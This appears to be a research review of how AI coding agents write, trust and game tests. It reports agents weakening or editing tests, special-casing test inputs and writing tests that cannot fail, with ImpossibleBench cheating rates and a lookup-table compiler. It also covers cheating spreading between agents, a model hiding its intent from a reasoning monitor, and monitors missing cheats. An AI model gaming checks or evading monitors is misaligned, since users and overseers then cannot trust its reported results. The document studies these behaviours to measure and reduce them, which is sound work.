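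In 239 stages with a false pass, the previous stage had gone well (or there was none) and the agent's checks exercised every acceptance criterion. Wrong logic or a misread specification caused 54.4% of these failures, and a missed case or partial implementation caused 24.3%. For 60 of these stages, the lead author looked up the first requirement the code violated. The specifications stated it outright in 34 cases and implied it in 12, and the existing project implied it in the other 14. The agents had the information in all 60 stages, but neither their code nor their tests reflected it.

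### Tests written after faulty code

A model that writes the code first can copy its mistakes into the test. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how much this matters with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three sets of Python problems: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, which is the hardest and often requires outside libraries. They collected faulty programs in four steps:

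1. Each model wrote ten programs for every problem, working only from the description.
2. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave a wrong output on at least one of the benchmark's reference tests. They discarded programs that crashed.
3. They also discarded programs that failed more than half of the reference tests, because those faults would be too easy to find.
4. If several programs remained for a problem, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

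The models then wrote tests in two ways. In the first, the model received the request for tests after the faulty program in the same conversation, as when a user asks an assistant for code and then for tests. The researchers inserted the chosen program as the model's own earlier answer, so that every method faced the same faults. In the second, the model started a new conversation and saw only the problem description. A test detected a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution.

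Tests written from the description alone detected about 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the code. The gap ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and was statistically significant for all five models.

Reading the faulty code was enough to make the models detect fewer faults. When they received both the description and the code in a new conversation, their detection rate was 13.2 points lower on average than with the description alone. Giving them only the code lowered the rate by just another 1.9 points, a difference that wasn't significant for any model. When the models had the code, they apparently relied on it and made little use of the description.

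Reasoning prompts didn't make up for the loss in fault detection when models could see the code. Konstantinou and colleagues had the models summarise the code before testing it, reason step by step, or question and correct their first set of tests. With the code in view, the fault detection rate for these methods was 13.4 to 15.5 points lower than for a plain request based on the description.

Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains why the tests written from the description found more faults. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions and 7,789 when it questioned its own work, yet the larger set found fewer faults. Line coverage was above 95% for nearly every method that included the description. The other tests were often more likely than the description-only tests to use an input on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently, but they detected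 the fault less often, which suggests that they expected the faulty output. The researchers didn't check the expected values directly, so this is an inference. When they made the MBPP descriptions vaguer, the description-only tests still outperformed tests written with the code in view by 10.6 to 14.0 points.

Even so, tests written from the description missed three-quarters of the faults. These faults were hard to catch by design, since each came from a problem the model had already got wrong and most of the reference tests had missed it. The 25% detection rate therefore doesn't estimate how many ordinary bugs such tests would find. The study used only faulty programs, so it also can't show which order produces more false alarms on correct programs.

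When a model writes the test first, it can carry a misreading from the test into the code. In *Do Code Language Models Follow Tests?*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models instructions with two valid readings, such as "Remove duplicates from a list," where the output could keep the original order or be sorted. They held the instruction and the example inputs fixed and changed only the expected outputs. Qwen3.8-27B followed the second of the two readings in 21.1% of cases when it saw only inputs, and in 70.3% when it saw outputs that matched that reading. This helps the user when the test is correct, but when the test is wrong, the model will often write code that passes it without doing what the user wanted.

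### Tests that protect a fault

Agents also write regression tests for changes they have just finished. In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) asked what happens if the finished change contains a mistake. They took 145 merged pull requests from the Python libraries SciPy, Qiskit and pandas and introduced 60,780 small faults into the changed code. They kept only the faults that the project's own tests missed and that a model could detect with a test when given both the faulty and the correct code.

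Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty change. It received the old code, the faulty new code and the difference between them, and had up to six turns to produce a test that covered the changed lines and passed. The researchers ran each test on the faulty code and on the correct code.

| Type of test | On faulty code | On correct code | SciPy (%) | Qiskit (%) | pandas (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
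| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9 | 8.4 | 16.9 |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6 | 69.5 | 41.4 |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9 | 19.7 | 37.0 |

A fault-enforcing test checks for the faulty behavior as if it were required. In one SciPy example, the fault inverted a check for a missing optimizer, so an ordinary call raised an error. The generated test asserted that the call should raise the error, so it passed, and it would fail once somebody fixed the check.

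The procedure favours such tests because tools of this kind normally accept a test only if it passes on the current code, which excludes every test that reveals a fault. The fault-revealing tests in the table exist only because the researchers also kept tests that were still failing when the turns ran out. Reporting those failures to a developer would have given some warning, although invalid tests outnumbered fault-revealing ones by more than six to one.

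Most of the enforcing tests also lasted. Charoosaei and colleagues carried 2,480 pairs of faults and tests forward through each project's later pull requests. At the end, between 83% and 91% of the tests still enforced their fault, and most of the rest had dropped out because developers rewrote the faulty code. The projects' own tests exposed the fault at some point for 36.3% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6.1% in Qiskit and 7.6% in pandas. An enforcing test stays fixed like a planning agent's goal condition φ, but correct code does not satisfy it. An agent that later tries to fix the fault will therefore see a regression test fail, which normally means that the repair has broken something.

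The faults were artificial, and some were unrealistically obvious. The study also used one fairly small model, which saw the faulty code but hadn't written it. The exact rates may not carry over to agents testing their own mistakes.

### Wrong tests that spoil correct code

A wrong test can also make an agent break correct code. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025), four models wrote a program and ten tests for each problem, ran the tests, and revised the program if any failed. The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems solved before and after one revision, when the model saw the details of the failure.

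| Model | First version | After revision with its own tests | After revision with correct tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.1 | 89.0 | 93.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.5 | 87.2 | 97.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 | 74.4 | 84.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 86.0 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

In one case, GPT-4o wrote a correct function called `can_arrange`, but the model's own test expected 1 for an input whose correct answer was 4. The test failed, and the model changed the function to make the test pass.

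GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each HumanEval problem. About 90% of the expected outputs were right, but all ten were right for only 59% of the problems, and one wrong output is enough to start a needless revision. If the mistakes had been scattered at random, only about 34% of the sets would have been free of them, so they must have been concentrated in certain problems, probably the ones the model found hard. With 20 tests per problem, only 48% of the sets were free of mistakes, and the revised programs solved 87.8% of the problems instead of 89.0%.

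Self-written tests do more harm when the model's first program is usually right. On HumanEval and MBPP, most first programs were correct, so a failed test was more often a false alarm than a sign of a real bug. On LiveCodeBench, which is harder, GPT-4o solved only 46.0% of the problems at first, so a failed test was more likely to reflect a real bug. Revision raised the score to 49.3% when the model learned only that its program had failed, but to only 46.4% when it also saw the test's expected output, which might be wrong.

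Chen and colleagues also tried hiding the verdict and the expected output from the model. The model saw the test's input and the values of the program's variables during execution, and judged whether those values made sense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on LiveCodeBench rose from 55.8% to 57.1% after one revision, while revision with the full test results had lowered it. The gains were small and not universal, but this method uses the test's input without relying on the expected output, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

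These models date from 2024, and the procedure pushed them to revise after every failure. Current agents that can decide for themselves tend to dismiss failures instead. In FeatureArc, 367 stages ended with a failing test, and the agent dismissed the failure as unrelated to its change or older than it in 321 of them. The agents rarely had evidence for this, since they had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those 321 stages. Many of the dismissals still did no harm, because 45.2% of the stages that ended with a failing test were correct.

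### A fresh context or a different model

If shared mistakes come from a shared conversation, writing the tests in a new conversation should reduce them. Sion and April tested this in an experiment with preregistered main hypotheses. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services and wrote tests for them. One service handled documents and payments, one handled room bookings, and one handled equipment loans. Other sessions then wrote tests without seeing the builder's conversation. The researchers ran all the tests on versions of the services with 46 deliberate faults. They ran the whole process five times for each service.

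| Who wrote the tests | What the tester could see | Faults detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7 |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code as well | 95.4 |
| GPT-5.5, fresh context | Specification first, then code as well | 85.1 |

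When both used the same model, the two-stage tester did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and equally well on the other 34. One fault involved payment keys, which prevent a repeated request from charging a customer twice. The builder had correctly tied each key to a user but never tested what happened when the same user logged in again, so its tests missed a faulty version that tied keys to a login session.

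Some of the gain may come from extra effort, because the tester that read the code also received up to six mutants that its tests had failed to kill, and could add tests for them. The larger limitation is that every program the builder wrote was correct, so the experiment shows that tests written in a fresh context cover behaviour the builder left untested, but not whether they would catch a misunderstanding present in both the builder's code and its tests.

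Konstantinou and colleagues found that reading the code made tests much worse, while Sion and April's testers did slightly better with it. The quality of the code may explain the difference. Konstantinou's models read faulty code, while Sion and April's read correct code, which is a reliable guide to what a test should expect. An agent has no guarantee that its code is correct. Writing the first tests from the specification and freezing them before opening the code, as the two-stage tester did, protects them from any errors in the code.

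The specification-only stage also exposed ambiguities. The researchers had deliberately left some points undecided, such as whether an empty payment key was valid. In the two-stage condition, the same-model tester flagged that ambiguity in all five runs, while the builder and GPT-5.5 never did.

Fresh testers made mistakes too. Only 0.7% of the two-stage tester's tests expected something the correct program didn't do. But each set contained many tests, so a rule that every test must pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. That count was initially 14 because the experiment's software ran some tests without their arguments and recorded them as failures. The builder noticed this in one run, explained the error, and didn't change its code.

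Tao and colleagues, whose ExecCritic uses a separate test agent, warn that separate contexts don't make errors statistically independent. In their example, a bug occurs only when a list is empty. An agent that overlooks this case may repair the function for non-empty lists and then test it only with those. A second agent can overlook the same case without seeing the first one's work. Even when Qwen wrote its own tests in a fresh context, they weren't useful to it.

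A different model might have different blind spots, but the evidence that using one helps is mixed. In Sion and April's study, GPT-5.5 detected fewer faults than a fresh session of the builder's own model. In ExecCritic, Qwen did better with GPT-5.6 Sol's tests than with its own. Neither comparison isolates the effect of different blind spots, since the other model may have been a worse or better tester overall.

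*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) comes closer to separating the two, although its models judged finished answers and didn't write tests. Models were biased towards accepting wrong answers when they checked their own work or that of a model from the same family. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, models accepted each other's mistakes more readily when their answers were more similar. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own answers and the most from having a model from another family check them. If the same holds for tests, a second model is worth adding when it fails on different problems and writes tests about as well as the first.

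## How often do agents cheat or weaken tests to make them pass?

A fresh tester can catch mistakes that the coding agent missed, but its tests are usually still files. An agent that can edit those files can make a failing test pass without fixing the code, and it can also cheat without changing the tests. Measured rates of such cheating range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. Nearly all of these rates come from tests that someone else gave the agent, so they are only indirect evidence about tests that agents write themselves.

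### Weakening a test or correcting it

Test weakening means changing, skipping, loosening or deleting a valid test so that unfinished work passes. Correcting a test means changing one that was wrong so that it matches what the requester wanted. The two can look alike in a project's change log, as in these edits to the customer table test and the monthly export test:

```diff
- assert len(clean_customers(ROWS)) == 5
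+ assert len(clean_customers(ROWS)) == 4

- assert exported_ids(shop) == [1]
+ assert exported_ids(shop) == [1, 2]
```

Each edit makes a failing test pass by replacing one expected value. The first edit corrects the test if the project's login code treats Ann's two addresses as the same customer. The second edit weakens the test, because the manager wanted cancelled orders left out and order 2 is cancelled.

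The evidence for whether an agent corrected a test or weakened it is mostly outside the edit. The best evidence is the request, along with anything in the project that settles what it means. A program already known to be correct would also help, since it passes a valid test and fails a wrong one. The agent's working record may also show why it made the change. An agent that had just read the login code had a reason to expect four rows, but one that wrote only "the export returns both orders" described the program's output without giving a reason to expect it.

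Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *FrogNano*, a report on a small coding model, used the reference solution to distinguish adapted tests from weakened ones in real runs. In one SymPy task, the correct repair removed an error message, so an agent that replaced a test expecting the error was only adapting the test. The researchers considered weakening clearest when an agent removed an assertion or made it accept more outputs. They found it harder to classify a new expected value that is as strict as the old one but matches the agent's own wrong solution, as in the export example. The agent may believe its solution is right, but the manager still gets a test that accepts an export with cancelled orders in it.

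### Kinds of cheating

Test weakening is one form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Two taxonomies from 2026 classify reward hacking by coding agents. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an automated review that looked for seven risky behaviours in runs by the team's model Qwen-Turbo. Kim and colleagues (2026) use 17 codes, some of which only select runs for closer inspection. The table lists the main behaviours that involve tests and gives the Qwen Team's rates where its taxonomy has a matching category.

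| Behaviour | What it looks like | Share of Qwen-Turbo's runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Editing or skipping tests | An assertion accepts more outputs, or a marker switches the test off | 3.69 |
| Changing the test setup | New settings leave some tests out of the run | 8.25 |
| Special-casing test inputs | The code recognises a test's input and treats it differently | 30.00 |
| Altering how results are compared | A returned value counts as equal to anything | – |
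| Hiding errors | The code suppresses the reported error and leaves its cause in place | – |
| Writing tests that cannot fail | The assertion is true whatever the code does | – |
| Claiming passes never observed | The closing message reports passing tests, but no run shows them | – |

The Qwen Team calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and its examples show that the rates include behaviour that isn't proven cheating. In its example of test tampering, an agent that had been told to leave the tests alone created a new test file to reproduce a bug. That may have broken a rule, but it didn't weaken any tests. In its example of special-casing, an agent working on a date library added a branch to its code because of the settings in a visible test. Programmers often read tests to learn what the code should do, so the 30% probably includes a lot of ordinary work.

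Qwen-Turbo passed the grading tests in 47.3% of runs with test tampering and 41.5% of runs with changes to the test setup, compared with 60.0% of runs overall. This doesn't show that tampering lowered the pass rate, because agents may tamper mainly when they are stuck. The Qwen Team had also removed some of the easier shortcuts beforehand. Finding an existing solution, such as the developers' own patch, was the behaviour most associated with success, with a pass rate of 72.3%.

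Kim and colleagues examined 2,499 runs of FrogNano on SWE-bench Verified. Search rules flagged 546 of them, for example because the agent had edited a test file. Language models then judged the flagged runs and confirmed only 31 as cheating, or 1.2% of all runs. Elsewhere in their report, Kim and colleagues give rates of 2.5% and 3.07% without explaining the difference. All three rates are low, and the many false alarms show that counting edits to test files would greatly exaggerate the problem.

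Weakening a grading test was the most common confirmed attempt to cheat. It couldn't succeed, because the harness restores the grading test files before grading. Kim and colleagues report that no attempt led to a solved task, but this conflicts with their worked example, a Django run they describe as a confirmed and effective hack.

### ImpossibleBench

An agent's intentions are hard to judge from a record of its work, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. An honest solution then fails, and any pass means the agent broke its instructions.

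Claude Sonnet 4 changed the tests in two ways. For a one-off task, it altered a single expected value, for example from f(2) = 4 to f(2) = 5. For a conflicting task, it kept the original assertion and added another that contradicts it. The benchmark has 349 tasks of each type based on SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each type based on hard problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the original code and the developers' fix failed the altered tests.

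Eight models from 2025 attempted the tasks. They could read and edit the tests, submit up to ten times, and see which tests had failed. Their instructions were to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on LiveCodeBench, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.

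The models also cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheating runs. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special-casing, altered comparisons, and code that returned different answers to the same call.

An agent that passes an impossible task has always broken its instructions, but it hasn't always weakened a test. In one example, Zhong and colleagues had altered a test so that it wrongly required two references to a Python class to be different objects. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed the assertion and added a comment explaining why. This disobeyed the order to leave the tests alone, but it corrected the test. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of the edits were corrections like this one. A user who had forbidden edits would have reason to object to any of them, but only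 the edits that weaken tests let unfinished work through.

The wording of the prompt strongly affected how often models cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. One of those prompts told them to follow the specification and also to "pass all tests", which is impossible on these tasks, so that result partly reflects contradictory instructions, but the other prompt didn't mention passing the tests. The strictest prompt, which told the models to stop at a flawed test and not to shape their code around it, reduced the rate to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. Wording mattered less on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, where a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

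Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but it couldn't prevent special-casing or altered comparisons.

Letting the agent end the run early was more effective for OpenAI's models. In the main experiment, the prompt told agents to stop if a test was wrong, but the harness kept running for a fixed number of turns and returned each failed submission with feedback. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run by submitting a request for human help. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Performance on the original tasks dropped slightly.

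This option serves the same purpose as f in Goal(s, P, f), a construct from older agent languages in which the agent gives up on s once f becomes true. A harness that only accepts passing tests has an s but no f, so if a test is wrong, the agent can't finish honestly however long it works. This should be rare with carefully reviewed tests, but may happen fairly often when an agent has to satisfy its own frozen tests. Han and colleagues found test hacking in only about 1% of TDFlow's runs, but those runs used human-written tests, most of which a correct patch could pass.

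A second model reading the records missed many of the cheats. On the LiveCodeBench tasks, Claude models acting as monitors detected 86% to 89% of them. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57% to 65%. In one missed case, an agent was supposed to stop Django from using an outdated database setting. An altered test required the outdated setting to take priority, so the agent wrote code that gave it priority, and the monitor accepted the agent's explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

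### Newer models

The 2025 rates are a poor guide to current models, some of which cheat far less. The safety company Gray Swan reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios, in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA lists more of the tracker's results in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026): 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

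Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers much more than weakening tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model's score therefore doesn't measure how often it would edit a test. The tasks also differ from ImpossibleBench's, so comparing GPT-5's 54% with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% doesn't show how much models have improved.

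Some newer models still cheat on ImpossibleBench. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) studied 103 recorded runs by Qwen3.5-27B, an open model released in 2026, on the benchmark's LiveCodeBench tasks. The model passed by cheating in 42 of them.

Firmer prompts can reduce cheating, but not for every model. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks using three prompts. The average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest prompt, which warned that cheating would count as failure. But four models cheated more when warned, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test machine. The agents mostly cheated by looking for the answers rather than changing the tests.

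In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which Astra was told that a chess game would measure its ability. Astra secretly used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five games. The sample is small, but it suggests that some apparent cheating comes from rules that can be read in two ways. The instruction "make the tests pass" is also ambiguous because it doesn't specify whether the agent may change the tests.

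Public complaints show that people report test tampering outside the laboratory, but not how often it happens. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents, and a language model labelled 45 of them (1.2%) as test tampering. Nobody has verified the complaints, and nobody knows how many runs went well or how many users failed to notice a weakened test. In Milanese and colleagues' study of Java projects, pull requests with agents had lower odds of deleting a test than those without, which is some reassurance about the code that maintainers accept.

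### How cheating spreads between agents

How often an agent cheats can also depend on what other agents have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. As in ImpossibleBench, each programming problem had a faulty test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the test. The instructions forbade writing code that passed the faulty test, and doing so counted as cheating.

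Agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of submitted work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave single agents that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, and removing it from the team instructions reduced cheating in teams to 4 of 68 (6%).

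In this experiment, telling agents that passing the tests counted as finishing made passing the goal, and cheating became about seven times as common. That instruction is close to the definition of an acceptance test. The experiment's tests were faulty, so the effect may be smaller when an honest solution can pass.

The first accepted cheat had an even larger effect. Among Luna agents who could see an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. With one accepted cheat in view, GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see a teammate's accepted cheat.

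Rejecting a cheat did not always stop later agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record still copied the behaviour. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat may work as permission, which fits the finding that agents copied the same code more often when the record labelled it accepted. Vaid also suggests that a cheat may show the agent a method that works, which would explain why many agents cheated after seeing a rejected one.

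A warning from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule sharply reduced cheating if it came before the cheat had been accepted. In one experiment, 20% of agents cheated after the warning when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted.

Cheating sometimes carried over to new work. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat received a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% baseline. Starting a new conversation may therefore remove most of the influence.

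Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, the results show how cheating spreads more clearly than how often it begins.

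### Tests that agents wrote themselves

There is very little direct evidence about how often agents weaken tests they wrote themselves. ImpossibleBench and Vaid's experiments gave agents tests that were already written. The closest measurement comes from Yu and colleagues, who counted the TDD-Agent failures in which the agent either discarded a valid test or broke correct code to satisfy a wrong one. These made up no more than 8.1% of failures with any model, and only the first kind is test weakening. The measurement also covers only one system on one benchmark, and that system invites the agent to change its tests.

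Kim and colleagues leave tests that agents write themselves out of their hacking rate. Their rubric has a code for a new test that the agent presents as proof although its assertion cannot fail, but they give no rate for it. In their example, from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the agent asserted that every threshold was at most 1 *or* at least 0, which is true of every number. The agent presumably meant *and*, and they note that such a test may be an honest mistake. They also don't count skip markers that an agent adds to its own temporary tests.

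Weakening is also harder to detect when the agent wrote the test. If the agent writes a strict test, sees it fail and loosens it before committing, the commit history shows only the final version. A researcher would need the full record of the run, and would then have to decide whether the first version was right. In most settings the agent may also change its own tests, so the researcher can't identify suspicious cases by looking for broken rules.

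An agent may have little need to weaken its own tests, because many of them are weak already. In Req2Test-Bench, many tests ran a faulty line of code without detecting the fault. Unfinished work can pass tests like these without any cheating.

### How training can produce the habit

Developers train many coding agents with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, tests grade the attempts, and training makes the actions in the successful ones more likely. FrogNano's training uses eight attempts per task and gives attempt j the score

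A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R).

R_j is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all eight attempts. The reward is 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, apart from a small penalty for length and reduced credit for runs that hit a limit. A positive score makes the attempt's actions more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts pass honestly, one passes by special-casing a test input, and five fail. The mean is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so all three passing attempts, including the cheat, score (1 − 0.375)/0.48, or about 1.3. Now suppose the task is harder and only the cheat passes. The mean falls to 1/8, the standard deviation falls to about 0.33, and the cheat's score rises to about 2.6. The training signal for cheating is therefore strongest on tasks where honest attempts fail.

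A faulty test can make an easy task hard to pass. The Qwen Team describes a training task with the instruction "Code to delete a dataset", whose test required an output message with a typo. A program that deleted the dataset but spelled the message correctly would get no reward, while an agent that could see the test would pass by copying the typo. Training on enough tasks like this can teach a model to follow the test when it conflicts with the request, which is the behaviour that ImpossibleBench measures.

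The Qwen Team also compared training with and without a monitor, which read the record of each attempt and reduced the reward for suspicious behaviour. Reviewers updated the monitor's list of suspicious patterns as the model found new shortcuts. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of runs (%) | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered the monitor | 37.76 | 1.31 |
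| Passed the tests and triggered the monitor | 28.57 | 0.56 |
| Passed the tests without triggering it | 40.22 | 60.53 |

Late in the unmonitored training, the pass rate could stay high while the share of clean passes fell sharply. This is good evidence that rewarding passes alone can encourage shortcuts. But the monitor looked mainly for agents that found the existing repair online or in the project's history, so the experiment provides less evidence about weakened tests. The same monitor set the penalties and counted the cheats, so a model that had learned to evade it would be counted as clean. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which this happened with a monitor that read the model's reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intention.

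During FrogNano's training, new tests that the model couldn't see graded its work, so editing tests was less useful. Over five rounds of training, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 61.5%, and confirmed cheating attempts stayed at or below about 3% after every round. This fits the idea that training strengthens only the shortcuts it rewards, but Kim and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on tests it could see and change.

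## What can be wrong when every test passes?

An agent can leave the tests unchanged, make no attempt to game them, and still deliver work that doesn't do what the user asked. Even valid tests check only a finite number of situations. Sion and April point out that the agent can stop at any program that passes the tests, and that far more programs pass the tests than satisfy the specification. In planning, by contrast, any state that satisfies the agent's goal condition φ achieves the goal, because φ defines the goal.

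Suppose an agent is writing a small database program. One table lists employees with a name and a department number (`dept_id`), and another lists departments with a number (`id`) and a title. In the query language, SELECT picks columns, JOIN matches rows from two tables, and GROUP BY gathers rows that share a value so that the program can count them. The agent tests each feature with one query:

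```sql
-- SELECT: passes
SELECT name FROM employees;

-- JOIN: passes
SELECT name, title FROM employees
JOIN departments ON dept_id = id;

-- GROUP BY: passes
SELECT dept_id, COUNT(*) FROM employees
GROUP BY dept_id;
```

A user then asks how many people work in each department, by title:

```sql
-- JOIN and GROUP BY together: fails
SELECT title, COUNT(*) FROM employees
JOIN departments ON dept_id = id
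GROUP BY title;
```

This query fails with an unknown-column error. The agent wrote separate code for JOIN and GROUP BY, and the GROUP BY code looks for its column only in the table named after FROM. That table contains `dept_id`, but `title` is in the joined table. The three tests are valid, and together they may run every line of the program, in which case line coverage would not reveal the bug.

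A program with ten features has 45 possible pairs and 120 sets of three. Nobody can test every combination in a large program, so whoever writes the tests has to guess which ones matter.

### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how often programs fail in this way. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the JSON data format, whose reference solution has about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, whose reference solution has about 110,000. For each task, the agent receives a specification, some starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, most of which exercise one feature each. It can run these tests and revise its program many times. The researchers then run an average of 93 held-out tests, most of which combine features. The specification warns the agent that people will use the features together, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

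The measure is the gap

Δ = s_val − s_test,

where s_val is the share of visible tests the program passes and s_test is the share of held-out tests. One agent's database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, so Δ = 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points. Its GROUP BY code couldn't find columns that came from a join, the same fault as in the example above.

A small gap doesn't mean that a program is good. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

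The agents were Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source OpenCode with several other models. Nearly all of them came close to passing every visible test, but their scores on the held-out tests varied widely.

Larger programs had larger gaps. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th percentile of the gap rose by 27 points (the paper's abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). The longer tasks also had fewer visible tests for their size, about one for every 840 lines of the reference solution, compared with about one for every 100 on the short tasks. Part of the trend may therefore arise because the visible tests checked less of the larger programs.

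Models that scored higher on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had smaller gaps, though even the strongest had some gap. Weak and strong models had almost the same visible scores, so a user who saw only those scores couldn't have told them apart.

More attempts didn't reliably narrow the gap. Each agent worked inside a search method, an outer program that repeatedly prompts the agent for improvements and selects which version to build on. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search, and for Codex and Claude Code it rose in the later steps. The largest gaps often grew too. Zhao and colleagues work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, one of the three search methods they compared, but the results don't consistently favour it. AIDE produced the best held-out score with Codex but the largest gap with OpenCode. With Claude Code, all three methods had gaps of 43 to 48 points.

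### Is every gap reward hacking?

Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking, but a gap can also appear because the agent is unable to make the features work together, or because it is able to but stops too early when every test it can see has passed. Their formula does not distinguish between these causes. Three C compilers, which translate C code into machine code, show how different the causes can be.

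| Compiler | Visible tests passed (%) | Held-out tests passed (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, lookup table | 97 | 0 | 97 |
| Codex, earlier version | 53 | 43 | 10 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8 | 83.3 | 14.5 |

The lookup table is clearly a cheat. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" then matched each test program to its stored output. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, but AIDE selected the lookup table because it passed more visible tests. A search method that selects by visible score can therefore select a cheat even if the agent rarely produces one. When Zhao and colleagues inspected a selection of the programs, they found few deliberate exploits. They much more often found features that worked only in isolation and missed edge cases, and they accept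 that an agent can build isolated features without meaning to game the tests.

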